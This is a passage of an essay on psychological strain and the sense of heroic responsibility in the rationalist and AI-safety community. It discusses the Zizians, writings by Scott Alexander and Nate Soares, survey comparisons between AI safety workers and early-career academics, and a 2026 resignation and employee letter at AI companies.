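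Brennan says that the Zizians felt like heroes, among the most important people who had ever lived. This is the closest anyone comes to connecting them with the stories. But the group has no known former members, and Brennan admits that any account of its inner life is speculative. Tens of thousands of people must have read the same novel, so if it contributed to what a dozen of them did, something else has to explain why the others behaved so differently.

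### Self-criticism and guilt

Some rationalists reply that they have heard these warnings before and have acted on them. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), Scott Alexander compares their critics to people who have never read any economics but tell economists that markets sometimes fail. He writes that rationalists know earlier attempts to remake society by reason ended in disaster, and that he has reviewed books about several of them. He also denies that rationalists reject expertise, citing a recent survey in which about 20% of those over 30 had doctorates. He expects that they are still making terrible mistakes but hopes these are new ones.

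A commenter partly on Alexander's side wanted to distinguish between what rationalists do and what most of them have discussed. That distinction weakens Alexander's essay as a defence against charges of strain. He was answering general complaints about arrogance and cultishness, and he published it about six months before Taylor's breakdown. People at MIRI could have explained how cults work, and Taylor says she already knew about the worry that MIRI was a cult when she joined. She thought an unusual ideology was fine as long as it was reasonable.

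Soares's essay series "Replacing Guilt" deals with strain directly. He began it in 2015, the year he took over at MIRI, for readers who use guilt to make themselves work. He argues that guilt is useful only as a threat. If the prospect of guilt makes someone keep a promise, it has worked, and she never has to feel guilty. If she feels guilty every week, the threat has failed and she should find out why, as she would with any other plan that kept failing. Soares keeps the meaning of "fault" that Yudkowsky seems to have preferred, a commitment about the future, but drops the blame.

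Soares also advises readers to find a pace they could keep up indefinitely rather than wait to relax until the work is done, because there will always be more of it. In another essay, he advises against letting one's mood follow the state of the world. Someone who feels as grim as the facts seem to warrant will feel equally grim every day, so she learns nothing from the feeling and becomes worse at helping. He still wants readers to care enormously about the outcome and to look for ways to change it.

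The essays show that a person can hold something very like heroic responsibility without punishing themselves over it. Soares had decided at fourteen to save the world and was still working on it in his thirties. His advice may not have reached those who most needed it. Taylor worked for him from 2015 to 2017, when he was publishing much of it, and still came to believe that saving the world was uniquely her job. What colleagues admire may influence an employee under pressure more than her director's writing about rest.

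### Strain in other fields

Surveys suggest that milder forms of strain are common in AI safety. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, has described a survey in which the typical respondent reported six psychological problems related to the work. Just over half said these problems made them at least moderately less effective. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most were still functioning but struggled to rest or stay motivated.

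Those numbers mean little without a comparison. One effective altruist asked an AI model to find similar figures for academics early in their careers:

| Problem | AI safety workers | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% often did |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of a disorder in one study, 17% in another |
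| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had depressive symptoms in one study, 24% in another |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thinking of leaving | 45%, including those who thought of cutting back | 51% |

The surveys asked different questions, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. The person who compiled the surveys thought their overall similarity suggested that fear of extinction might contribute less to people's unhappiness than long hours, competition and insecure jobs. He pointed out that attributing the unhappiness to fear of extinction is more flattering, because it makes the unhappiness a sign of how important their work is.

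A critic objected that young academics are badly paid and have few permanent jobs open to them, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers are equally unhappy, the critic argued, something else must be the cause. The reply was that many of them do face those pressures. Programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, but the field had only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Most fellowships last a few months, after which people must apply for something else. MATS has recently accepted between 4% and 7% of its applicants.

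The comparison also leaves out guilt, which 56% of the AI safety workers reported, because nobody supplied a figure for academics. Guilt is the feeling that Harry's speech would most obviously produce. Academia is also the wrong field for testing the effect of high stakes, because academics such as historians don't think lives depend on whether they take a weekend off. Intensive-care nurses or pandemic planners would be a better comparison, though nobody seems to have made it. If they felt much less guilt than alignment researchers with similar hours and job security, the ethos would be a plausible reason.

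### A resignation and a letter

Urgency can lead people to act alone or together. In 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The resignation looks more like something Harry would do. But Coxon and the signatories could have formed their views while working at AI companies, so crediting or blaming the novel for either act would require knowing what they had read and whether it changed their minds.

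Coxon could resign without anyone's agreement, but his decision isn't an example of the unilateralist's curse, which concerns actions that seriously harm others. Leaving a job mostly hurts the person who leaves, and if he was wrong about the danger, Anthropic could hire someone else. He did give up whatever influence he had inside the company, and a person who cared only about the outcome would have had to weigh that loss against the attention his departure attracted.

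Hardly any single signature matters on a letter signed by 1,100 people, so someone who would act only if she could change the result by herself wouldn't bother to sign. Critics expect would-be heroes to neglect this kind of small contribution. The number of signatures doesn't prove that urgency usually leads to collective action, though, because nobody counts the employees who resign quietly or stay and say nothing.

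Someone still had to draft the letter, persuade the first few colleagues to sign it, and keep asking until hundreds had signed. The employees who did this took responsibility for something outside their job descriptions, and they could succeed only by getting other people to act.
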